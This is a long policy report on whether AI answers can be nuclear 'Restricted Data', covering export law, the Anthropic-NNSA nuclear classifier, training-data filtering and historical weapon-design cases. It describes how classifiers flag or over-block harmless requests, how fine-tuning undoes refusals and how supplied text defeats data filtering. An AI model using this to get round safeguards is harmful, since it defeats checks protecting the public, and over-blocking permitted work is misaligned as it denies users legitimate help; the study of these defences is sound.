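If the First Amendment applies, a ban on text about a particular subject must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is surely a compelling interest, but the Act's phrase "all data" is not narrow. The government's best recent precedent may be a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that the groups were about to attack. That case differs in that the defendants wanted to help particular groups, whereas a chatbot answers anyone.

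Judges have been more willing to let the government regulate software for what it does. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona let the prosecution of an engineer accused of exporting nuclear simulation software proceed, despite his argument that code is speech. That may help the government regulate model weights more than written answers. Requiring approval before a model is released would still resemble a prior restraint, as the policy analyst Adam Thierer suggests in an article by Encode, an AI advocacy group.

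Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, but they take from it both the idea that combined public facts can be secret and the easily met version of "reason to believe". A developer with good lawyers would contest both points, and nobody knows how an appeal court would decide them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict some AI research, also discusses the nuclear law and notes that the case might have given the Supreme Court a chance to rule on that law if the government had not withdrawn.

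### Whether federal law displaces state AI rules

If the Act does cover AI, it might also prevent states from regulating the same risk. Zhang and Henderson discuss SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable if their models had helped cause mass casualties from nuclear or other weapons. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that such laws may fail under "field preemption", the rule that states cannot regulate a subject Congress has reserved entirely for the federal government. As evidence, they say the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law.

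The part of the Atomic Energy Act on cooperation with the states preserves their power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. That clause is limited to that part and does not mention secrecy, so it does not settle whether states may regulate nuclear secrecy. But the Supreme Court has left the states some room to act on nuclear matters. In 1983 it let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons, although only the federal government may regulate their radiation safety. In 1984 it held that the Act did not bar punitive damages under state law against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker. The liability after a disaster that SB 1047 proposed looks more like the 1984 case than like a state secrecy law.

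California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a nuclear weapon. The law excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, and it lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security. Both provisions make a conflict with the Atomic Energy Act less likely. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027.

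The more serious threat to these laws has come from Congress and the president. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a broad moratorium on state AI regulation, but Congress later removed it from the budget bill. Republicans tried again that November through the annual defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. That attempt also failed, and President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* covers. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one. In mid-2026 there was still "no overarching set of federal regulations" for AI, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

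### Export control as another route

Export law may cover AI outputs more easily. It restricts the transfer of technical information to foreigners as well as the shipment of goods. In December 2025, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argued that the existing rules already apply, because they define controlled information by its content and not by who wrote it.

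The article also reports that the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on the arms export rules, tested models from four leading American developers. The testers asked straightforward questions and used no tricks to get past safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the test did not establish that they were accurate.

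| | Atomic Energy Act | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear weapons, fissile material and its use for energy | Military equipment and many civilian technologies with military uses |
| Who may not receive it | Anyone without authorisation | Foreign nationals and destinations, depending on the technology |
| Public information | Covered until officials declassify it | Generally exempt |
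| State of mind | Intent or "reason to believe" for the main offence | None needed for civil penalties |

Export law also gives a clearer answer about who is responsible. The foreign user is the recipient, and *Just Security* treats the company that deployed a closed model as the exporter because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Under the civil rules, the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. The exemption for public information would not always protect the company, because a model can synthesise something that no source contains, and a reply to one user is not a publication.

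Other export rules deal directly with weapons. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Americans and American companies may not support the development of weapons of mass destruction, even when none of the technology involved is otherwise controlled. The Energy Department's separate rule on assistance to foreign nuclear programmes exempts publicly available information.

Companies would find this very hard to obey. Whether an answer is legal can depend on the user's nationality, which a model can't verify, and an expert may need hours to classify a single piece of technical information. *Just Security* concludes that blanket restrictions would cripple the models, and asks the government to focus on the most sensitive subjects and consider what foreign models can already do.

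On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Hoefer (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) compared the order to the department's "is informed" letters, which impose licence requirements on one named company without a general rule.

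That order restricted access to entire models and did not identify any output as secret. The R Street Institute objected that an American could still have asked the model a question and sent the answer abroad. The Atomic Energy Act would cover one American disclosing Restricted Data to another, but no official appears to have used it against an AI developer.

### What officials have said about AI and Restricted Data

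No federal agency seems to have stated publicly whether an AI output can be Restricted Data. In October 2024 a presidential memorandum directed the Energy Department to develop rapid tests of whether models could create or worsen nuclear risks, including classified tests that use Restricted Data. The memorandum left open whether the models' answers could themselves be Restricted Data.

The Department of Energy's policy for its own staff, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes a little closer. It warns that generative AI tools may produce "controlled information" and tells staff to handle such output under the existing procedures for data spills. The policy does not mention Restricted Data or apply to the public. A notice on classified information and AI from the government's Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) mainly covers what agency staff may type into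 AI systems and does not discuss whether a system could create a secret.

Two members of Congress evidently think a model can generate Restricted Data. The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), a bill they introduced in the House on 27 July, would have the national laboratories test the most advanced models for nuclear risks. Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes "the generation of restricted data". The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) says the programme would run for seven years and report to Congress on whether more legislation is needed. Even if the bill passed, its definition would not decide who is criminally responsible under the 1954 Act.

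Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions. They also want smaller developers to have a formal way to ask, since private conversations with officials work only for a handful of large companies. But they doubt whether restricting information is the right approach. Morland and a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 both worked from public sources without AI. If ordinary people can soon use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, they suggest, governments should perhaps focus on the steps between knowing how a weapon works and having one.

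## The view that AI developers should withhold the knowledge themselves

An AI developer can keep weapon knowledge out of its model's answers without anyone invoking the Atomic Energy Act. On this view, companies should voluntarily withhold information on a narrow set of subjects, with advice from officials who know which facts are sensitive. Physicists similarly held back their fission papers in 1940, though no law required them to.

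A developer can remove dangerous documents from a model's training text, train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags conversations on a forbidden subject. All of these methods require someone to decide what is dangerous, and the people who know most about nuclear weapons are not free to explain. A company working alone would have to guess, and would probably block a lot of harmless physics and miss facts whose importance only a weapon designer would recognise.

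Voluntary withholding avoids most of the free-speech objections to Restricted Data, because the First Amendment limits the government and leaves private companies free to decline to answer questions. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech the government dislikes. The Energy Department can advise a developer to withhold information, but a threat would be harder to defend in court.

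### How Anthropic and the government built a nuclear classifier

In April 2024, Anthropic began joint testing with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, a way of finding a system's weaknesses known as red teaming. A pilot programme that ran until February 2025 let them test its successor too. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before. There, the testers could ask questions and judge answers that might themselves be secret.

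After a year, officials had to share what they had learned with a private company. According to Anthropic, NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapon development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it, and the team turned it into a classifier that works rather like a spam filter. The company could therefore learn what a suspicious conversation looks like without learning how a weapon works. The government had found no similar compromise in 1979, when it had to tell a court that Morland's article was largely right in order to stop its publication.

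Checking the classifier was harder, because NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its customers' conversations. Instead, Anthropic used NNSA's examples to generate hundreds of test questions, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of questions at more than 300.

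### Detection rates, false alarms and live use

In preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

These percentages also imply that nearly three-quarters of the test questions were harmful. The classifier's only errors were missing 5.2 per cent of the harmful questions. Those misses made up 3.8 per cent of all the questions, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. If the set contained just over 300 questions, only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 questions is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent.

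That uncertainty matters because dangerous conversations are rare in real use. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier is run on a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000, about half the conversations it flagged would be harmless. A classifier like this needs a further check on the conversations it flags.

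Anthropic found the same in deployment. When it announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, it was already running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. Another system, which reviews groups of flagged conversations together, used the extra context to identify them as discussion of the news.

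In an unplanned test, the classifier also flagged deliberately worrying questions that some of Anthropic's red teamers sent Claude without knowing the classifier was running. This is good evidence that it can catch open attempts at misuse, but weaker evidence that it can catch a careful weapon programme that hides its purpose. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for live use.

Anthropic described the classifier as a way to monitor for misuse, and did not say that a flag stops the answer. If a model answers a long series of technical questions and then refuses one, the user may infer that the refused question was important, much as a foreign government might learn from an official's confirmation. Monitoring avoids this problem if the user never sees the flag, but the user may already have the answer by the time anyone reviews the flag.

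### Removing the knowledge from training data

A classifier on a company's servers can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without it. The developer can train the model to refuse before releasing it, but other people can undo that by fine-tuning it (training it further on new text). A more lasting approach might be to keep the model from learning the material.

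O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch and tested them with questions that were harmless in themselves but covered subjects related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Their filter began with a simple search for specialist terms. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training text contained too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier trained on some 198,000 labelled examples could then read the remaining documents and decide which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. The researchers made two versions:

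- The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught. This was 8.42 per cent of the main training text and 9.36 per cent of the text for a shorter final phase.
- The weak filter treated the main text in the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, and so removed only 4.96 per cent there.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, which didn't let them compare the possible answers. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge. The largest gain was in resistance to fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred training steps, whereas the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly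 undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the subject to the training text. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' test scores. They suspected that even false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Filtering has a serious weakness when the model can look things up. The researchers had the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract with the question, and a model with a search tool could find such text itself. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using supplied text, so the two methods worked better together. But no defence in the study stopped someone who could both retrain the model and give it the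 relevant passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a document through a model could usually find it without one, so the model may add little. This is a good argument when one document contains the whole secret, but it is less convincing when the facts are spread over hundreds of papers, because the model can then do the work of the study group that Ray Kidder described to Hans Bethe in 1979.

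Models may be able to deduce withheld knowledge more easily in nuclear physics than in biology. Much of biology consists of experimental results that nobody could deduce, whereas a physicist can work out a good deal from general principles. Even if a developer removed every document on weapon design, the underlying physics could remain, and removing that too would make the model useless to engineers. The models in the study were also small, and the researchers didn't train them to compete with the best of their size. By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. This doesn't show that they could design a weapon, but a model that can do original physics depends less on having read the withheld information.

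For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the sensitive material and let it consult a separate database only when a vetted user is asking. The company would then have something like a system of security clearances.

Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filtered harmful content from their training data, but according to the same study, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The account of training in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models is no more specific. It lists "deduplication and classification" among the filtering methods but does not name any subjects.

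### Nuclear risk in recent system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Earlier cards discussed nuclear risk in some detail. For its o1 model, OpenAI asked nine radiological and nuclear specialists, screened for experience in industry and government, to question a version without safety training. It also used 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to the spread of weapons, and 87 that called for expert or practical knowledge. On the larger set, the finished o1 scored 20 per cent better than the earlier GPT-4o.

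The newest cards give far more space to other dangers. The catastrophic risk tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card cover chemical and biological weapons and the risks of AI acting on its own, and a separate chapter covers cyberattacks. No heading mentions nuclear weapons. The card names several outside groups that helped test for biological risk, including SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics. The next card, in November, seems to have had the same priorities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through that card's findings on biology, autonomy and cyberattacks but has no section on nuclear risk. OpenAI (2026) begins its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra with cybersecurity, where the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level.

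AI developers may well still be testing their models for nuclear risks out of public view. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations, and its framework published under California law covers radiological and nuclear threats. The industry has also chosen to say little publicly about this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, runs an *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on the subject could reveal dangerous information or draw attention to it.

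Although there are good reasons not to publish the results of a classified test, a developer could still state that government experts had tested a particular model and whether it had passed, without revealing weapon information. Otherwise, outsiders have to trust both the company and the agency. Companies may also have a legal reason to keep quiet, if Zhang and Henderson are right that a developer's own warnings could count against it.

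### Heidy Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, criticised the classifier as "security theater" in a WIRED article by Gault (2025), *Anthropic Has a Plan*. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her view, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect.

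Her argument is strongest against the testing. If the early models had never learned anything secret, the experts' failure to get secrets out of them would be weak evidence of how good their questions were. Her argument is weaker against the classifier. The government has long held that public facts can add up to a secret, and at least two secret weapon reports were on open library shelves for years. A developer also can't know in advance when a model will become able to work out sensitive results, so it makes sense to build the classifier early.

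Khlaaf also objects to letting largely unregulated companies have sensitive national security data. NNSA reduced this risk by writing a list it could share, which may contain no Restricted Data. Private companies have also handled nuclear secrets for decades, and NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud computing system for secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services.

But that doesn't fully answer her, because a nuclear contractor accepts binding security rules before it sees anything secret. In its account of the partnership, Anthropic doesn't say what rules apply to the indicators. Anthropic also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar systems with NNSA. That would protect more models, but more companies would hold information about what officials look for.

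She also doubts that language models are precise enough for nuclear work, because they make mistakes in basic mathematics. That criticism dated quickly, since the models Anthropic released in November 2026 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The broader concern about reliability is still reasonable. Anthropic reports that experts who tested the September model on chemical and biological weapons found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often than other users did.

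If a model's answers to nuclear questions contain similar errors, they would help a beginner less than their fluent prose suggests, which weakens the case for both the classifier and trusting the model. Trained physicists could correct the mistakes and would gain more, but they also need the least help with the theory.

Even the word "safeguards" can mislead. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that in nuclear policy it means detecting any misuse of nuclear material or technology early, to deter the spread of weapons. Inspectors look for misuse partly by checking that no uranium or plutonium is missing. Anthropic's classifier only reads conversations, so it can't replace those checks.

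### Relying on companies to keep their own rules

A voluntary safeguard works only while the company keeps it running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where it collects human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself.

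In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, obtained attack plans from four leading chatbots, according to its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). None of the plans were nuclear.

Companies can also block too much, as officials did with Restricted Data. Anthropic said in September that its cybersecurity classifiers would still block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". But companies have a commercial reason to correct this that classification officers lack, because frustrated customers can go elsewhere. The same card reports fewer false alarms than at the launch of the previous model. Anthropic offers looser restrictions to vetted organisations working in the life sciences or cybersecurity.

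Competition can undermine withholding on subjects where a company should refuse. Anthropic offered its nuclear work to other developers to use "if they choose", and a developer that declines may attract the users the others turn away. The Atomic Energy Act would apply to every developer within reach of American law, at least on the government's reading. But a company can start withholding an answer the day it learns of a problem, and can reverse a mistake just as fast, without waiting for Congress to amend a statute.

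The voluntary approach is better suited to a closed model whose developer wants to cooperate. It protects much less against a careless developer, and very little once a capable model's weights are public.

| | Withholding by developers | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line | The company, with advice from NNSA on nuclear subjects | Congress, through the definition in the Act; the Energy Department decides what to release |
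| Legal force | Mainly company policy and terms of use; California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks | Criminal penalties and court injunctions |
| Who is bound | The company and its users; rivals can choose differently | Anyone under American law, on the government's reading |
| Means of appeal | A request to the company, which may offer vetted access | The courts can review an injunction or prosecution, but publication may have to wait for months |
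| Reach over open-weight models | Classifiers stay behind on the company's servers; filtering of training data goes with the weights, but users can supply the missing text | An injunction could stop a release in advance, but could not recall copies that people have already downloaded |

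## Whether independent discovery can be stopped

The Restricted Data rule and voluntary withholding by AI developers both work only while a secret is hard to discover. If competent people can work it out using a library, withholding it does little more than slow them down. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine young physicists in Philadelphia who, soon after the Second World War, wrote a manuscript from published sources to show that scientific secrecy was futile. But explaining roughly how a bomb works is much easier than designing one. In the 1960s, one of the government's weapon laboratories set out to learn whether outsiders could design one too.

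### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts stopped asking which country would be fourth and began to talk about the "Nth country". In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates to act as a small country's bomb designers. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University that collects declassified records, has published what officials have released about the project.

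The two physicists were David Dobson, from the University of California, Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for an ordinary job at the laboratory. The physicists had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive power. A few such weapons were supposed to give a small country real influence abroad.

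The physicists could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical help. They had to avoid secret information, and they could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the laboratory's report, said the writing rule prevented leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Many people at Livermore knew how real bombs worked, so an unguarded reaction from one of them could have saved the physicists months of work.

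Livermore expected the work to take a year, but the physicists finished their draft report in December 1966, after nearly three years of part-time work that added up to about three person-years. They chose the harder of two known types of weapon, partly because they found it a more appealing problem, and acknowledged that they could have designed the easier one much sooner. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique of the experiment, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

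The design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in the style of an evening news broadcast. They did not learn whether the weapon would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

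Most of the evidence behind that verdict is still secret. Anything the physicists wrote about weapon design was secret from creation, even if they drew it from open sources, so they needed clearances to do the work. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, classified their report as Secret Restricted Data. Introducing the briefings, Frank said that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the team had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded.

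The government has since released parts of Frank, Dobson and colleagues' *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), but its reviewers cut the main conclusions, the bibliography and most of the design chapters. A list of the publications that proved useful would save a later designer much of the search. The reviewers also cut the physicists' account of possible security leaks they had noticed at the laboratory and in print, so outsiders can't tell how much of the design came from the physicists' own reasoning and how much from leaks.

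Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a few able physicists could design a basic nuclear weapon without being told any secrets. It was a single trial, and the three had some advantages. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of later literature on related subjects. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But a government that wanted a bomb would also choose its people carefully, and it could employ more than three.

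Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment could not show that a small country was able to make one. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because understanding is much harder to pass on. The result also doesn't extend to hydrogen bombs. The physicists considered their design credible without an explosive test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. This supports the point about testing that Ray Kidder made to Hans Bethe in 1979.

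### Phillips and Rotow

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper on how to build an atomic bomb, and the press made him famous as the "A-Bomb Kid". He is often cited as an amateur who worked out a secret from public sources. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, he said he got the answer to one difficult practical question by telephoning a company. Anyone could have made the same call, but getting an answer from an expert is not quite independent derivation. Phillips received an A for the paper, which is weak evidence that his design would have worked.

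*Time* reports that the federal government classified the paper, and that public facts became "a top-secret document" once Phillips had assembled them. If that is right, officials used the compilation argument against a private student three years before they used it against *The Progressive*. Many sources repeat the claim that the paper was classified, but few document it. In 1980, Representative Paul McCloskey counted the people whose writing the Energy Department had classified. His count, which the House Committee on Government Operations printed, includes Charles Hansen and the Harvard student Dmitri Rotow but not Phillips.

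McCloskey did not present his count as complete, so it does not disprove the story. Officials in 1976 also had no duty to announce a decision to classify the paper, and such a decision could have left no public trace. If the paper contained Restricted Data, then on the government's reading it was born secret without any such decision. It remains unproven that anyone in the government decided to classify it.

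The government did classify Rotow's paper, but his case is a poor example of independent derivation. In May 1978 he found a weapon report on the open shelves at Los Alamos and wrote about it. A year later he went back for the American Civil Liberties Union to research what weapon information was publicly available, and he copied a second report. A librarian watching him work discovered that someone had declassified that report by mistake. Rotow had shown that the government could not keep track of its own secrets, which is a different weakness from the one Livermore had tested.

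According to McCloskey, Energy Department officials thought that Morland, Hansen and Rotow could not have reached their ideas unless someone at the department had leaked information. They had a point about Rotow, since the government itself had put the reports on the shelves. Morland may also have learned something from the officials he interviewed.

### Gas centrifuges and laser fusion

The writers were mostly trying to rediscover what the government already knew. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes their disputes from cases where private companies invented something new. Companies began to do that in the 1960s, and the government had to decide what power it had over them.

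In 1960 several American companies wanted to start research on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. According to Richard Hewlett's history for the House Committee on Government Operations, the Atomic Energy Commission felt unable to refuse, because private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and a ban would have left American companies behind. But the commission feared that centrifuges would make enriched uranium cheaper and let countries produce it in small, easily hidden plants.

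The commission decided to use its access permits, which let companies see Restricted Data if they accepted its security rules. A permit holder also had to share its technical results and license its inventions for government use in return for royalties. From April 1961 these terms applied even to companies that did not want to see government data, so the commission was in effect claiming control over whatever those companies discovered for themselves.

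By 1964 the commission's own contractors were far ahead of private industry, and its staff proposed to stop sharing centrifuge data with companies. Under this plan, the companies would have continued their own research under Part 26, a regulation on private data that the commission never issued. The staff also considered forbidding private people to pass on or receive any Restricted Data about centrifuges, but rejected the idea because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking people's property without compensation. European work continued outside the commission's control, and in 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together.

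Laser fusion raised the same problem late in 1969, when KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the commission about its work. KMS hoped to produce energy, but its research could also have helped people design hydrogen bombs. With Part 26 shelved, the commission relied on no-cost contracts, in which a company receives no money but accepts the government's security rules.

The commission's lawyers had argued against relying on such contracts only two years earlier. They thought it would be "very unorthodox" to require private people to sign them, because a government normally issues orders rather than negotiating for obedience. A company could also bargain over the terms, which it could not do with a regulation.

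Officials had a second means of control in the patent system, and they used it to impose a secrecy order on Keith Brueckner's fuel pellets. The research continued, and in 1979 Brueckner, still with the company, was one of the experts advising a study of government control of the field.

An inventor had few ways to avoid the government. The Act required anyone who made an invention useful for producing or using fissile material either to apply for a patent or to report it to the Energy Department within six months. The department could read a patent application and ask for a secrecy order, or it could decide that a reported invention contained Restricted Data. The committee doubted that the two options gave inventors a real choice. In the late 1970s, secrecy orders that the department had placed on privately owned applications lasted 11 years on average.

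In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission also published a notice to "any person" working on isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment. The commission told them to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that officials could advise them on classification. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, later told Secrecy News that officials had "a long history" of approaching people in the private sector about work that needed review.

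### SILEX

An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, in 1992. The American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified parts of the process as privately generated Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The department's regulations required this public notice, which did not describe the classified parts.

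Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called this the first such use of the Act in more than twenty years and "a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech". The newsletter later described SILEX as the only case ever, and had to publish a correction. Weston-Dawkes remembered at least one other, which involved a different method of laser enrichment. His predecessor Bryan Siebert recalled that the government had also considered some of KMS's technology classified. If the people who ran the system had to rely on memory, outsiders probably don't know how many private discoveries the government has made secret.

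The decision did not stop the work on SILEX. According to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, the United States and Australia had signed an agreement in May 2000 to allow commercial use of the process in America, and the classification put the project under both countries' security rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina. FAS reports that it and other arms control advocates had opposed the process, arguing that it carried distinctive risks of spreading nuclear weapons. In 2016 the company developing SILEX in America agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium for a possible plant in Kentucky from the Energy Department, which had classified the technology.

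### The present rule on private discoveries

The department has since rewritten the regulation it used for SILEX, but it kept the main safeguards of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), which require a personal written decision by the Secretary and a public notice. The notice must protect the interests of the private party as well as national security.

The regulation does not specify whether a private inventor has to treat a discovery as secret while waiting for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide whether to classify it. Under the current text in the eCFR, officials presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the director of the Office of Classification has ruled on it. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify private information.

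The regulation also directs anyone who holds material that may contain Restricted Data to have the government review it before publication. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that nobody could require private citizens to submit their work for review, after Energy Department witnesses testified that requiring this of private researchers was a particularly complex problem. The present regulation reads as though the department can require it, but most of the sanctions it lists are reprimands, suspensions and dismissals, which would not worry a writer who does not work for the government. The Act's criminal penalties for communicating Restricted Data would still apply to such a writer.

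Under the regulation, a company with a new enrichment process can expect officials to start by presuming that details of the critical steps and components are secret and that general descriptions of the process are open. The clause on the Secretary's duty refers to information from people "in the United States", so foreign inventors appear to fall outside it. SILEX was an Australian invention, but an American company had bought the rights and the Australian government cooperated.

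### Who the government could control

The government controlled companies much more successfully than writers, mainly because companies needed things from it. A company needs a licence and a supply of uranium to run an enrichment plant, its investors want patents, and in the 1960s the government had the best technical data. KMS approached the commission before any official knew about its research.

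The government did not stop these companies from making discoveries. It learned about KMS's laser fusion work from the company itself, and it classified parts of SILEX after nine years of development. Its rules affected who could learn about the discoveries and how the companies could use them.

Private writers needed only a publisher, and publication in one small newspaper was enough to end the case against *The Progressive*. According to McCloskey, Justice Department and FBI officials indicated at the 1980 hearings that they had little hope of convicting private citizens under the Atomic Energy Act. A senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee blamed the two agencies for not enforcing the law aggressively enough. Government scientists took a greater risk, because they could lose their clearances and careers.

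The public record probably makes control look weaker than it was. Disputes reached the newspapers when writers ignored the government, but a researcher who dropped a paper after a telephone call, or an inventor who abandoned an idea under a secrecy order, usually left no public record. Weston-Dawkes's remark suggests that there were many quiet approaches, but nobody has published a count or shown how often people complied.

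The government had the least control over other countries. It could not forbid European companies to develop centrifuges, and it needed Australia's agreement to keep SILEX secret there. The centrifuge case weakens even the modest claim that secrecy delays other countries. When the commission was trying to control centrifuges in 1960, private European companies had already done much of the important work, so American secrecy could delay Americans more than anyone else.

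### AI models as independent derivers

An AI model has been trained on far more of the open scientific literature than Livermore's physicists could have read. Researchers have used harmless topics to test whether models can infer knowledge withheld from them by combining scattered facts.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave language models extra training on documents that each contained one small clue. In one test, the documents gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Afterwards, a model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned from the results of single coin tosses that a coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns. Finding a city from distances is also much simpler than designing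 a weapon, which has many parts that depend on one another.

A case from biology came closer to real research. In February 2025 Google announced that its AI co-scientist, a research assistant based on its Gemini model, had taken two days to propose an answer to a question about how genes spread between bacteria. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had reached the same answer after years of experiments but had not yet published it. The system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group that contained an important part of the answer, so it came closer to combining known pieces than to making a discovery from nothing. That may still be a problem for secrecy, since the compilation argument is meant to justify preventing people from combining public information in this way.

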